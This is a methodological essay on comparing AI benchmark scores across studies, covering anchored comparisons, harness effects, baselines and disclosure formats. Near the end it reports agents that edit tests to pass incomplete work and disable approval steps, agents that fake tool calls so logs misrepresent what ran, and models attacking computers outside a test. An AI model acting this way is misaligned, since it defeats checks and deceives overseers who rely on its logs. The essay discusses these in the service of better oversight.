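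4. Budget. Choose the unit that matters for the claim. If the longer runs have saved intermediate results, grade them at the smaller limit. This is only approximate if the system knew how much it had left, and without those saved results a rerun is necessary.
5. Grading environment. Regrade saved patches or answers with the same software in a clean container. No rerun is necessary unless the original environment also interfered with the agent's work.
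6. Scoring rule. Rescore both studies with the same treatment of partial credit, cheating and technical errors. This requires the checkpoint results or the full records of the runs.
7. Choice of published score. Use the same rule for both systems, such as the average of all runs or one effort level chosen in advance. If a study kept only its best result, it will have to run the others again.

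## What can be inferred when protocols do not match

When nobody can do the reruns, a reader can compare the two published scores only by assuming how the protocols relate. The simplest assumption is that both were equally demanding.

### Subtracting one score from the other

On that assumption, Study A's system leads by 81 − 76 = 5 points, with the 95% margin of error of 5.1 points calculated earlier. The interval of 5 ± 5.1 points describes how much the gap would vary if both teams drew new questions from the same pool and changed nothing else. If Study A's scorer was lenient, it would be just as lenient in every repetition, so its effect would never show up as variation. The measured gap has three parts:

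$$y_A-y_B=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(b_A-b_B)+(e_A-e_B)$$

Here $y$ is a measured score, $\theta$ is the score the system would get under a common protocol, $b$ is the number of points a study's own protocol adds or removes, and $e$ is random error from the choice of questions. The interval accounts only for $e$. With 50,000 questions per study, the margin of error would shrink to about half a point, but if Study A's scoring rule added 3 points, the estimate would still be 3 points too high.

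For a claim about models, $b$ also includes the effect of each harness. The coding experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues gives an idea of the size. The harness contributed a variance of about 16.7 squared percentage points there, compared with 6.7 for the luck of the questions in Studies A and B together. If each study's harness had a random effect of that size, the margin would be:

$$1.96\sqrt{6.7+16.7+16.7}\approx 12.4$$

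A lead of 5 ± 12.4 points is very weak evidence of a real difference. Even that margin of error is optimistic, because it is valid only if the pipeline is a random draw, and one team built this pipeline for the test.

Comparing separate studies is also less precise than comparing two systems on the same questions. Suppose both systems had answered the same 500 questions, with 60 that only Study A's system got right and 35 that only Study B's did. The gap would still be 5 points, but the margin of error would fall from 5.1 points to 3.8 because the questions that both systems got right or both got wrong would cancel out. This pairing is impossible when the studies use different questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method to more than two models and to questions that come in related groups. It compares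 six models that answered the same 1,497 questions and corrects for making 15 pairwise comparisons.

The plain difference between two models' scores can mislead when the models were not tested on the same exams. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 evaluations from ten exam systems. OpenAI's o1 averaged 95.4% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 92.0%, each over two evaluations. Both o1 evaluations used the US exam, while one of DeepSeek-R1's used the Chinese exam, where models tended to score lower. After adjusting for exam and language, the paper found similar accuracy for the two models.

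Sometimes even the sign of a difference between scores from separate studies is unreliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, mention one study in which Google's Bard chatbot scored 100% and another in which Bard scored 76% and ChatGPT-4 scored 83%. Comparing Bard's score from the first study with ChatGPT-4's from the second puts Bard 17 points ahead, but ChatGPT-4 led by 7 points in the second study.

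### Using a third model as an anchor

Medical researchers face the same problem when one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo. *Treatment Comparison in Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains that it's wrong to compare patients on drug A directly with those on drug B. Part of each group's improvement is a placebo effect, and one trial may have enrolled patients who were likely to do better anyway.

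Bucher and colleagues (1997), in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*, proposed comparing drugs from separate trials by how much each improved on the placebo in its own trial. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, which makes the groups within a trial comparable. In an AI evaluation, the models within a study are comparable because they answer the same questions, and a model that both studies tested can take the place of the placebo.

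Suppose a third model, running in the same plain harness both times, scored 70% in Study A and 74% in Study B. The adjusted difference is:

$$(81-70)-(76-74)=11-2=9$$

The third model scored 4 points lower in Study A, which suggests that Study A's test was harder. The adjustment therefore adds 4 points to the plain lead of 5. If all four scores have independent errors, the margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times 0.19+0.70\times 0.30+0.76\times 0.24+0.74\times 0.26}{500}}\approx 0.075$$

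The adjusted lead is 9 ± 7.5 points, which, unlike the plain difference, excludes zero. But it is less precise because it includes the errors of two more scores. Getting the margin back down to 5.1 points would take about 1,100 questions per study. Pairing the systems within each study could also narrow the margin, if results for each question are available.

The 9 points still reflect whole systems rather than the models alone. Study A's small model had fine-tuning, retrieval and voting, and the third model didn't, so the 11-point gap includes the effect of all three. The adjustment corrects for a harder test, but it doesn't show how the small model would perform without its pipeline.

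### What has to carry over

In an anchored comparison of two medical trials, the patients in one trial may be sicker than those in the other, provided this doesn't change how much the treatments help (Higgins, Jackson and colleagues, 2012, *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*). Similarly, one AI test may be harder than the other, provided the gaps between the systems stay the same.

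Suppose most of Study A's questions require facts that the pipeline's search step can find, while most of Study B's require calculations. The pipeline might lead the third model by 11 points on factual questions but by only 3 on calculations. On Study B's test, the pipeline's lead over the large model would then be 3 − 2 = 1 point, not 9. In Hardy and colleagues' terms, subtraction removes effects that every system shares but leaves the interactions.

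*The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* lists two further requirements. The anchor has to be the same in both studies, and the effects have to be additive on the scale of measurement.

The first of these fails in medicine if, for example, the two trials gave different doses of the shared treatment. A model's reasoning effort can cause the same problem. If the third model ran at low effort in Study A and high effort in Study B, the 4-point difference might be due entirely to effort, and the adjustment would then correct for a difference in question difficulty that didn't exist.

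Percentage-point differences often can't be added reliably near the top of the scale. Suppose Study B had used a much easier test, on which the large model scored 96% and the third model 94%. The adjusted lead would again be 11 − 2 = 9 points, which would give Study A's system an impossible 105% on Study B's test. Using log-odds instead gives about 96.6%, a lead of less than 1 point. With the original scores, the two methods nearly agree, since log-odds give 84% for Study A's system on Study B's test and adding 9 points to 76% gives 85%.

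The assumption that gaps carry over can't be tested with these four scores. Higgins and colleagues note that testing it requires a direct comparison of the two systems, which is missing here. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* therefore emphasizes examining how similar the studies are.

Where direct evidence exists, it sometimes disagrees with the indirect comparison. Bucher and colleagues tried their method of indirect comparison on two drug combinations for preventing a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. It gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one combination, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64. If 20% of patients on the worse combination fell ill, the direct trials would imply about 13% on the better one, and the indirect comparison about 8%. Both methods favoured the same combination, and the discrepancy could be due to chance (p = 0.11),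 but the indirect estimate of the benefit was much larger.

Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, checked 201 published networks of medical trials linked by shared treatments. They found statistically significant disagreement in 14% of the networks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Because the test misses many real disagreements, they estimate that 12–20% of the networks are truly inconsistent. That level of consistency is reasonable for medicine, but AI evaluations may not match it, because changing the harness can help one model a lot and another hardly at all.

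### Anchoring across different harnesses

Someone comparing models might also try to remove the harness's effect by choosing an anchor that ran in each study's own harness. Subtracting the anchor's score cancels that effect if the harness adds about the same number of points to every model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in all three harnesses, so their grid can be used to try this.

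Suppose one paper had reported only the results from the full harness and another only those from the minimal one. GLM scored 65.5% in the first and GPT scored 55.0% in the second, a plain difference of 10.5 points in GLM's favour. Kimi scored 60.5% and 52.0%, so the anchored difference is:

$$(65.5-60.5)-(55.0-52.0)=+2.0$$

This matches GLM's actual lead of 2.0 points in the full harness. But in the minimal harness GLM trailed GPT by 2.5, so the estimate is right for one harness and has the wrong sign for the other. The same calculation for every pair of harnesses gives these values for GLM's lead, in percentage points:

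| | GPT-5.4 in minimal | GPT-5.4 in improved | GPT-5.4 in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in minimal | −2.5 | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5.1 in improved | −5.5 | −2.0 | −5.5 |
| GLM-5.1 in full | +2.0 | +5.5 | +2.0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the direct comparisons, in which both models ran in the same harness. A reader comparing two unmatched papers would calculate one of the other six values, three of which favour one model and three the other.

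Anchoring narrowed the spread of the six unmatched comparisons, which range from −11.0 to +10.5 points without it and from −5.5 to +5.5 with it. Anchoring removed much of the harness's average effect, but the anchored results still don't show which model was better. Much of the remaining spread could be noise, so the grid illustrates the problem better than it measures how common the problem is.

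### Networks of studies

With enough studies, researchers can link systems that have no anchor in common. If one study compares A with C, another C with D, and a third D with B, adding the three gaps gives an estimate of the gap between A and B. A network meta-analysis combines all such paths with any direct comparisons.

Wang and colleagues' medical review applied network meta-analysis to 168 studies. For questions with a definite answer, its network contained 29 AI systems and a group called "people". Direct and indirect evidence disagreed significantly for three pairs, two of which included the "people" group. Human test-takers are a poor basis for comparison across studies unless the studies recruited similar ones, since students and specialists would score very differently.

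The review ranked the systems by a score from 0 (certain to be the worst) to 1 (certain to be the best). Some of the results are hard to believe. GPT-3, from 2020, got 0.77, slightly above Claude 3 Opus at 0.74. Med-PaLM 2 got 0.39 and ranked below ChatGPT-3.5, although it had outscored a simply prompted GPT-4 on most of the medical tests described earlier. Perhaps only a few unusual studies connected these systems to the rest of the network.

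Aeyeconsult ranked first for ophthalmology and second overall (0.92). If most of its evidence came from eye questions, its overall rank rests on the assumption that its advantage carries over to the rest of medicine.

Some systems are not connected by any chain of studies. Hardy and colleagues point out that a statistical model can still produce an estimate for them, but the estimate comes from the model's starting assumptions, not from data. A ranking can therefore include every system even if the studies don't connect them all.

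### One scale for many benchmarks

The most ambitious version of this idea links different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

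GPT-5's estimated capability at high effort is 2.65, and GPT-4o's is 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o. The fitting procedure works backwards from the published scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is probably harder, which helps to compare models tested on only one of them. The anchored comparison is a small version of the same method. If Studies A and B are treated as two benchmarks with a slope of 1, subtracting the third model's log-odds in each study cancels the benchmarks' difficulties. The remaining difference in capability is 0.50, the same as the adjusted difference in log-odds. Checking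 whether the slopes are equal takes at least two shared models.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to keep the links between benchmarks strong.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which the researchers acknowledge is false but find useful. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explain 81% of the variation on average. The capability values also correlate with METR's time horizons, which weren't part of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale.

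Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If one study tested a Claude model on code and another tested a Gemini model on images, a single capability score would not show this difference in strengths, which matters when choosing between the models.

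The method also can't separate a model's effect on scores from its harness's effect. Epoch AI ran some of the evaluations in a consistent setup, but the scores from outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that harness effects don't average out to zero, as random effects would, so adding benchmarks wouldn't remove them. A developer who tunes the harness for every benchmark would indeed keep an advantage in its model's estimated capability.

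These weaknesses matter less for long-term trends. The best models improved by about 0.55 units per year, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gap of 0.2 units is worth at most 5 points, so modest harness effects could easily reorder the top ten without hiding several years of progress.

The method is a poor fit for Study A's pipeline, which its developers trained for one subject. A high score in that subject is weak evidence of general capability, and Ho and colleagues' filter would exclude the pipeline because it has a result on only one benchmark.

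### When the system with fewer aids wins

Sometimes a reader only needs to know which system the differences in protocol favoured, not how large those differences were. Suppose Study B's plain large model had scored 87% instead of 76%, on comparable questions with the same scoring. It would have beaten Study A's pipeline by 6 ± 4.5 points despite having no retrieval, voting or fine-tuning.

Let $L$ be the large model's plain score, $S$ the small fine-tuned model's plain score, and $\delta$ the number of points that the pipeline adds to the small model. Then:

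$$L-S=\big(L-(S+\delta)\big)+\delta=6+\delta$$

If $\delta$ is zero or more, the large model's lead without the pipeline is at least 6 points, before allowing for sampling error. In the invented ablation, the fine-tuned small model scored 74% without the pipeline, so the actual lead would be 13 points, and the handicap makes the conclusion about the models stronger.

The original result, in which the pipeline scores 81% and the large model scores 76%, does not support such a conclusion. It shows only that $S+\delta$ is greater than $L$. The small model could be better than the large one, scoring 80% by itself with the pipeline adding 1 point, or worse, scoring 60% with the pipeline adding 21.

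A one-sided comparison can mislead if the aids lowered the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Suppose a rival model without any tools had scored 90% on the same tasks. A reader might have concluded that the rival was the better model, since it beat the 15-tool agent by 10 points with less help. But the agent with two tools would have beaten the rival by 10 points.

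The Vercel figures come from the company's own blog, and the test had only five tasks, so the whole improvement would amount to one task. It is still plausible that the harness lowered scores, because other harnesses have done so in controlled experiments. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment described earlier, Inkling scored 5.8 points lower in Pi, which has file-editing tools, than in a harness with only a command line. If Study A's pipeline lowered its small model's score by that much, correcting for it would remove almost all of the large model's 6-point lead.

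Some aids can't lower the expected score. For example, if a model gets five independent attempts and any success counts, it still gets credit whenever its first attempt succeeds. Majority voting may lower the score because wrong answers can outvote a correct one. The best evidence of a particular pipeline's effect is an ablation, like the one in which Study A's pipeline added 7 points to the fine-tuned model's score. Without an ablation, the winner's lead should be larger than any drop in score the aids could plausibly have caused.

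Predicting that the large model would still win if both models had the pipeline also requires assuming that the pipeline doesn't harm the *large* model. Study A's ablation can't establish this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a harness that its developers had tuned for one model and that produced a lower score with another.

The argument also covers only the differences the reader knows about. The plain model may have had a hidden advantage, such as test questions in its training data or an easier sample. Before calling a comparison one-sided, the reader should compare the tasks, permissions, attempts, budget and scoring and check which system each difference favoured. Even one substantial difference in the winner's favour can invalidate the argument, unless there is a good estimate of its size.

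### Why success shows more than failure

A win by an elaborate pipeline can be good evidence of what a model can be made to do, because one working setup is enough to show it. A plain model's failure is much weaker evidence of the model's limits, since its score is only a lower bound on what it could achieve.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite. Unless the second score depended on copied solutions, a known problem with this benchmark, the model could solve more than half of the tasks, and the first score understated what it could do.

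The harness may also account for most of the success, as it did in the original version of ComtradeBench. Such a result may be enough for someone assessing a risk, since a malicious user could run the same harness. But it doesn't show that the model would succeed on a similar task for which nobody has written a harness.

Repeating a failed test strengthens the evidence only about that setup. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate $p$ in that harness is probably below about 3%, because $(1-p)^{100}=0.05$ when $p\approx 0.03$. Another thousand failures would lower that limit but would not show how the model performs in a harness that keeps its notes or gives it a tool it lacked.

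## What a contextual baseline supports and how to state it

Study A's authors may want to print Study B's 76% next to their own 81% even when the comparison cannot be made fair. The 76% is then a *contextual baseline*, a number from another protocol shown for orientation and not as a control. The phrase is descriptive and has no standard definition, but other fields make a similar distinction. *A Systematic Literature Review of Empiricism and Norms of Reporting* (2021), which covers research on computing education, has separate categories for comparisons with data from before a treatment and comparisons with data the researchers produced in the same study, such as results from a control group.

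People use "baseline" and "reference" loosely for several kinds of number:

| Kind of number | Where it comes from | Example for Study A |
|---|---|---|
| Control | the same study and protocol, with a part of the system removed or replaced | the fine-tuned small model without the pipeline, 74% |
| Reproduced baseline | another team's system, which the authors run again under their own protocol | the large model on Study A's questions (not yet run) |
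| Contextual baseline | another study, under that study's protocol | Study B's 76% |
| Human reference | people who took the test under stated conditions | the average of 30 qualified people on the same questions |
| Ceiling | the highest score that correct answers can earn | 100%, or 96% if the answer key is wrong on 20 of the 500 questions |

A human baseline depends on who took the test and how. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline for a hard level may reflect better players than the typical one. A model can also beat the baseline. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute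 code, but warns that these results aren't comparable with the human tests because the human players had no such tools.

### What it can support

A contextual baseline is most useful for claims that would still hold if either score changed by several points. For example, Study B's 76% is good evidence that the questions are neither trivial nor impossible, since a large general-purpose model got 380 right and 120 wrong. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, so the model was doing more than guessing. The 120 errors are evidence that the questions are hard only if most of them were the model's mistakes and not faults in the answer key.

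*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) recommends printing the guessing floor beside every score. In one of its cases, on the PhraseBank dataset, the floor was 59.5%. So many of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's answers were ambiguous that its score depended heavily on the rule for reading them, and the range of possible scores included the floor. A reader couldn't tell from the score whether the model did better than guessing, let alone how hard the task was.

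A very low contextual baseline is weak evidence that a task is beyond current models, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Authors can also use the baseline to check whether their own result is plausible. If Study A's system had scored 30% or 100%, its authors would have had good reason to look for a broken parser or leaked answers. Epoch AI tries to match known scores when it tests a new host for a model. It ran GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, with several prompts and sampling temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. A new result of 50% would therefore suggest a fault, such as a host that cuts answers short. A plausible score doesn't prove that the test ran correctly, though, because two faults can cancel out.

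A contextual baseline can document what researchers had published by a certain date. For example, a report can say, "By March, Study B had reported 76% for a large model without tools." This is a claim about the literature, so its truth doesn't depend on anything in Study A. Calling 76% the best published score in March would also require a search for other results.

### What it cannot support

Comparison with the 76% baseline can't show that Study A's system is better, or by how much, because differences between the protocols may have produced some or all of the 5-point gap. Calling the gap a "gain" is also misleading, because it suggests that some system improved from 76% to 81%.

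The cause of the difference is harder still to establish, because the model, the training, the retrieval and the voting all changed together. This is common even within single papers. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, reviewed 325 experiments with AI coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. They found 298 comparisons in which more than one thing changed, such as the model and the harness. In 111 of these, the papers credited the proposed system as a whole, and in another 118 they gave no cause. (Language models did most of the annotation, and two of them disagreed on 8.5% of the codes, so the counts are approximate.)

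Two such numbers also can't measure the rate of progress. Suppose Study B tested a plain model and came out in January, and Study A tested an engineered pipeline and came out in July. The five-point gap can't be converted to ten points a year, because the two studies tested different kinds of system. The publication dates may also be far from the dates of the runs. Papers reported run dates for only five of Baltes and Treude's 325 experiments.

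A significance test doesn't solve any of these problems because, like the margin of error for the 5-point gap, it accounts only for the choice of questions and not for the protocols. For 81% and 76%, the standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of 0.054 with 500 questions per study and 0.006 with 1,000. The second result looks more convincing only because there are more questions, which doesn't correct for any difference in protocol.

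### Rewriting a faulty sentence

Suppose that Study A's abstract contains this sentence:

> Our fine-tuned model significantly outperforms the previous state of the art, improving accuracy from 76% to 81%.

"Fine-tuned model" leaves out the retrieval and the voting. "Outperforms" suggests that both systems took the same test, "significantly" suggests a valid statistical comparison, and "state of the art" suggests that the authors searched for better results. A first revision names both systems and reports their scores without declaring a winner:

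> Our fine-tuned small model, with retrieval and a vote over five answers, scored 81% (405 of 500). Study B reported 76% (380 of 500) for a large general-purpose model that answered once without tools.

Reporting the number of tasks solved helps readers judge results from small samples. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a "sixfold difference" between two coding harnesses in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% and 12%. The test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second.

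The second revision adds the differences between the studies and which system each probably favoured:

> Fine-tuning, retrieval and voting probably raised our score. The studies also used different samples of questions, which could favour either system.

The word "probably" needs some support. Study A's ablation provides it, since fine-tuning added 12 points to the plain small model and the pipeline added another 7. Writers who have no evidence about a difference should say that its direction is unknown.

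The third revision states which claims the authors are not making. In an abstract, the whole comparison might then read:

> Our system, a fine-tuned small model with retrieval and voting, scored 81%. In Study B, a large general-purpose model without retrieval or voting scored 76% on different questions. Retrieval and voting probably gave our system an advantage, so we do not claim that our model is better or that fine-tuning explains the difference.

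This is about three times as long as the original sentence. If space is short, the authors can move Study B's score to the main text, which is better than keeping it without the conditions.

### Tables that keep the numbers apart

A table that sorts all the scores in one column and prints the highest in bold is a ranking, whatever the caption says. Separate tables make it harder to subtract one study's score from another's by accident:

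| Run in this study, on the same 500 questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned, plain | 74% |
| Small model, fine-tuned, with retrieval and voting | 81% |

| Reported by another study, on different questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Large general-purpose model, plain (Study B) | 76% |

If the authors want to discuss the difference, they can list the conditions in a further table. This one adapts Baltes and Treude's method of coding each condition as held fixed, changed or unclear:

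| Condition | Study A | Study B | Status | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of questions | shared pool | shared pool | same | neither |
| Sample of questions | 500 | another 500 | different | unknown |
| Training for the task | fine-tuned | none | different | A |
| Retrieved documents | yes | no | different | A |
| Answers per question | five, with a vote | one | different | A |
| Treatment of badly formatted answers | not reported | not reported | unclear | unknown |
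| Test questions in training data | not reported | not reported | unclear | unknown |

Baltes and Treude code a condition as held fixed if a paper describes no change to it, even when the paper doesn't report its value. That is reasonable within one paper, where a single team usually runs everything with the same setup, but too generous across two papers. A condition marked "not reported" in both columns should therefore count as unclear.

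When one team has tested a model under two conditions, a table can give each condition its own column, as in ARC Prize's results for Astra. ARC Prize has said it will report and label both harnesses on its leaderboard from now on.

### When the headline drops the caveat

One objection to this careful wording is that people will quote only the number. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the benchmark's own harness gave 62.7%.

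A note beside the number may not be enough either. A forum commenter, intenex, called the comparison of Astra with Sol "extremely misleading" because it showed Sol at 7.8%, even though a note estimated that Sol would score about 30% with OpenAI's harness. If that estimate is right, the gap between the two models in OpenAI's harness is about 70 points, not 92.

The best way to keep a score from being quoted without its condition is to put both in the same phrase, so that anyone who drops the condition has to do so deliberately. Even a headline has room for this. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) includes both results and the main difference between them. No wording can stop a careless reader, but when an author publishes 99.9% without the condition, even readers who quote it accurately repeat the omission.

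### Caveats and weak baselines

A caveat can also be used to excuse a poor comparison. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) examined 50 papers on computer security and found that 12 lacked a proper baseline. Five had no baseline, and another five ran theirs in a nonstandard configuration. One paper simplified the experimental system but not the baseline, and another had a memory baseline that differed from the published figure by more than a factor of ten. In a further case, the authors compared their system with an unoptimised result although the original paper also reported an optimised one.

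A disclaimer wouldn't have fixed any of these comparisons. Authors should therefore report a contextual baseline only alongside a strong baseline they run themselves. When they take a number from another paper, they should explain why they chose it, so that readers can see whether a higher or better-matched score was available.

Building a strong baseline may be getting easier. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built simple baselines for nine tasks from published studies. Their median strength score was 0.88 when the model had each study's paper and data, and 0.82 to 0.83 without the paper's text. Without the training data, it fell to 0.17. Releasing the data may therefore help others check a comparison more than a longer description of the method would.

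### The Harness Card

Better disclosure lets later researchers turn a contextual baseline into a reproduced one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every submission to an agent benchmark include a *Harness Card*, a structured description with seven layers. The right-hand column summarises their entries for the full harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
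| Execution | computing environment, network access, time and step limits | isolated Docker environment; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | available tools, their descriptions, error messages | tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | agent loop, stopping rule, retries, recovery | up to three attempts; return to one of the last three saved states |
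| Observability | logs and saved states | full logs; ten saved states |
| Verification | answer parser, self-checks, tests | self-checks; validation of all output; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | permissions, limits on side effects, human approval | list of permitted tools |

Comparing two cards can show that one harness retried failed calls and the other didn't, but only an experiment can show whether the retries affected the scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that a reader could locate the source of a score difference by comparing two cards.

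Baltes and Treude note that the card also omits the harness version and the experiment's date and cost. To show why versions matter, they cite a study that ran 35 releases of Qwen Code with the same model and found that token use per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, with no increase in the share of tasks solved. Yet only 15 of their 325 experiments came with the exact version of every harness, and only 31 came with the full record of every attempt.

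Disclosure is also more useful in a shared format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common schema and a public collection of results, so that researchers don't have to extract settings from each paper by hand. According to the field list in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the schema requires information about the model and the source of the test data, but the time of the run is optional. Authors should report it anyway, because claims about what a system had achieved by a certain date depend on it.

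### A specification for harnesses that change

A card describes a harness at one point in time, but some agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. A card written before the run would not include any of these changes.

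Their *portable specification*, published in October 2026, therefore calls for five records:

1. what the developers released;
2. which parts may change, and on whose authority;
3. the configuration at the start of the run;
4. every important change during the run, with the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, and whether anyone reversed it;
5. the configuration and outcome at the end.

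The specification divides the harness into eight components instead of seven layers. They are orchestration, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. Sandboxing and permissions are separate components because either can fail without the other. An agent can delete the wrong files without leaving its sandbox, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has already escaped.

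Gertler and colleagues present the specification as a way to supply the content that a standard like the Harness Card requires and to extend it to changes during a run. The specification also differs from HarnessCard, another template with a similar name, which describes a harness once, at publication. Study A's pipeline presumably stays fixed, so one good description and a version number would probably be enough.

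The eight components come mostly from experience with coding agents, so they may not suit other kinds of agent. In the specification's worked example, which is based on Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code doesn't produce the three records for individual runs by itself. Companies may also regard their harness designs as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues expect the pressure to disclose to come mainly from leaderboards that require disclosure for inclusion and institutions that require it before they buy.

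Even a complete record may be wrong if the agent can tamper with it. During an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the logged commands differed from those the computer ran. Independent investigators found such fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The specification therefore requires logs that the agent can't edit and independent checks of the configuration.

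### A two-by-two grid

To separate the effects of models from those of harnesses, Zhang, Xu and colleagues require at least two models and two harnesses, with all four combinations run on the same tasks. The task order, environment, evaluation script, API settings and stopping rules must also stay the same. The harnesses should differ in a way that is likely to affect the results, such as how they summarise old material.

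Four cells from their own grid show what such a design can reveal:

| Model | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | +13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | +8.5 |

The full harness helped both models, but it helped GLM by 4.5 points more, which reversed their order. Besides the scores, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the harness variance, the model variance, the number of reversals and a measure of the interaction called partial eta-squared:

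$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squares, which measures how much variation comes from that source. If each of the two runs per cell counts as one observation, the sums are 10.1 for the interaction and 1.5 for error, so $\eta_p^2$ is about 0.87. This is weaker evidence of an interaction than it seems, because the error term covers only repeated runs of the same 100 tasks. The interaction could easily shrink or disappear on others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues themselves warn that $\eta_p^2$ tends to be too high in small grids.

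As in the larger grid, the ratio of harness variance to model variance depends on which harnesses are compared. It is about 24 in the four cells above, but replacing the full harness with the improved one cuts it to about 2.8 and removes the reversal. A two-by-two grid is good evidence about its own four combinations, but weak evidence about whether models or harnesses matter more in general.

Such a grid can be cheap to run. The selected final runs for all nine combinations in the experiment cost $215.79, of which the four in the table account for about $91. Completing the grid for Studies A and B would take about 3,000 model calls, to run the large model on Study A's 500 questions once plain and once in the pipeline.

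Reruns are sometimes too expensive or impossible. A single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000, and nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. In those cases, authors can still publish their questions, answers and logs so that someone with more money or better access can complete the comparison later. But when the missing runs would cost less than a hundred dollars, expense is an excuse, and a caveat isn't an adequate substitute for doing them.

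### One harness for every model, or one to suit each

Someone who fills in the grid still has to choose the harnesses. Epoch AI considers a standardised harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Tuning a harness separately for each model makes it hard to compare models directly and risks fitting the harness to the test.

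Developers object that a common harness favours some models over others. OpenAI made this objection to ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI mentions a similar case. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own API and the standard interface that many testers use for every model. This is the company's own figure, but even half that gap could easily change a ranking.

Running every model in one developer's product would not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that running a rival's model in Claude Code or Codex partly measures how well that model works with software built for another one. They prefer a neutral harness with numbered versions and wouldn't compare scores from different versions directly. They cite MLPerf, a set of hardware benchmarks, as a precedent.

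A neutral harness still suits some models better than others, so claims about the results should include the harness's name. "X scored higher than Y in mini-SWE-agent" is accurate even if Y would score higher in another harness. Where the budget allows, it is best to test each model in both the common harness and its provider's own. If X scores higher in both, there is stronger evidence that it is the better model. If the order changes, reporting that change is more useful to readers than giving a single ranking.

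The harness belongs in the comparison for buyers of complete systems, and it affects more than accuracy. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from OpenAI in which a production harness and system prompt reduced its models' tendency to attack computers outside the test by more than 100-fold, compared with its research setup. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, but a buyer who had seen only the research results might have badly misjudged the product.

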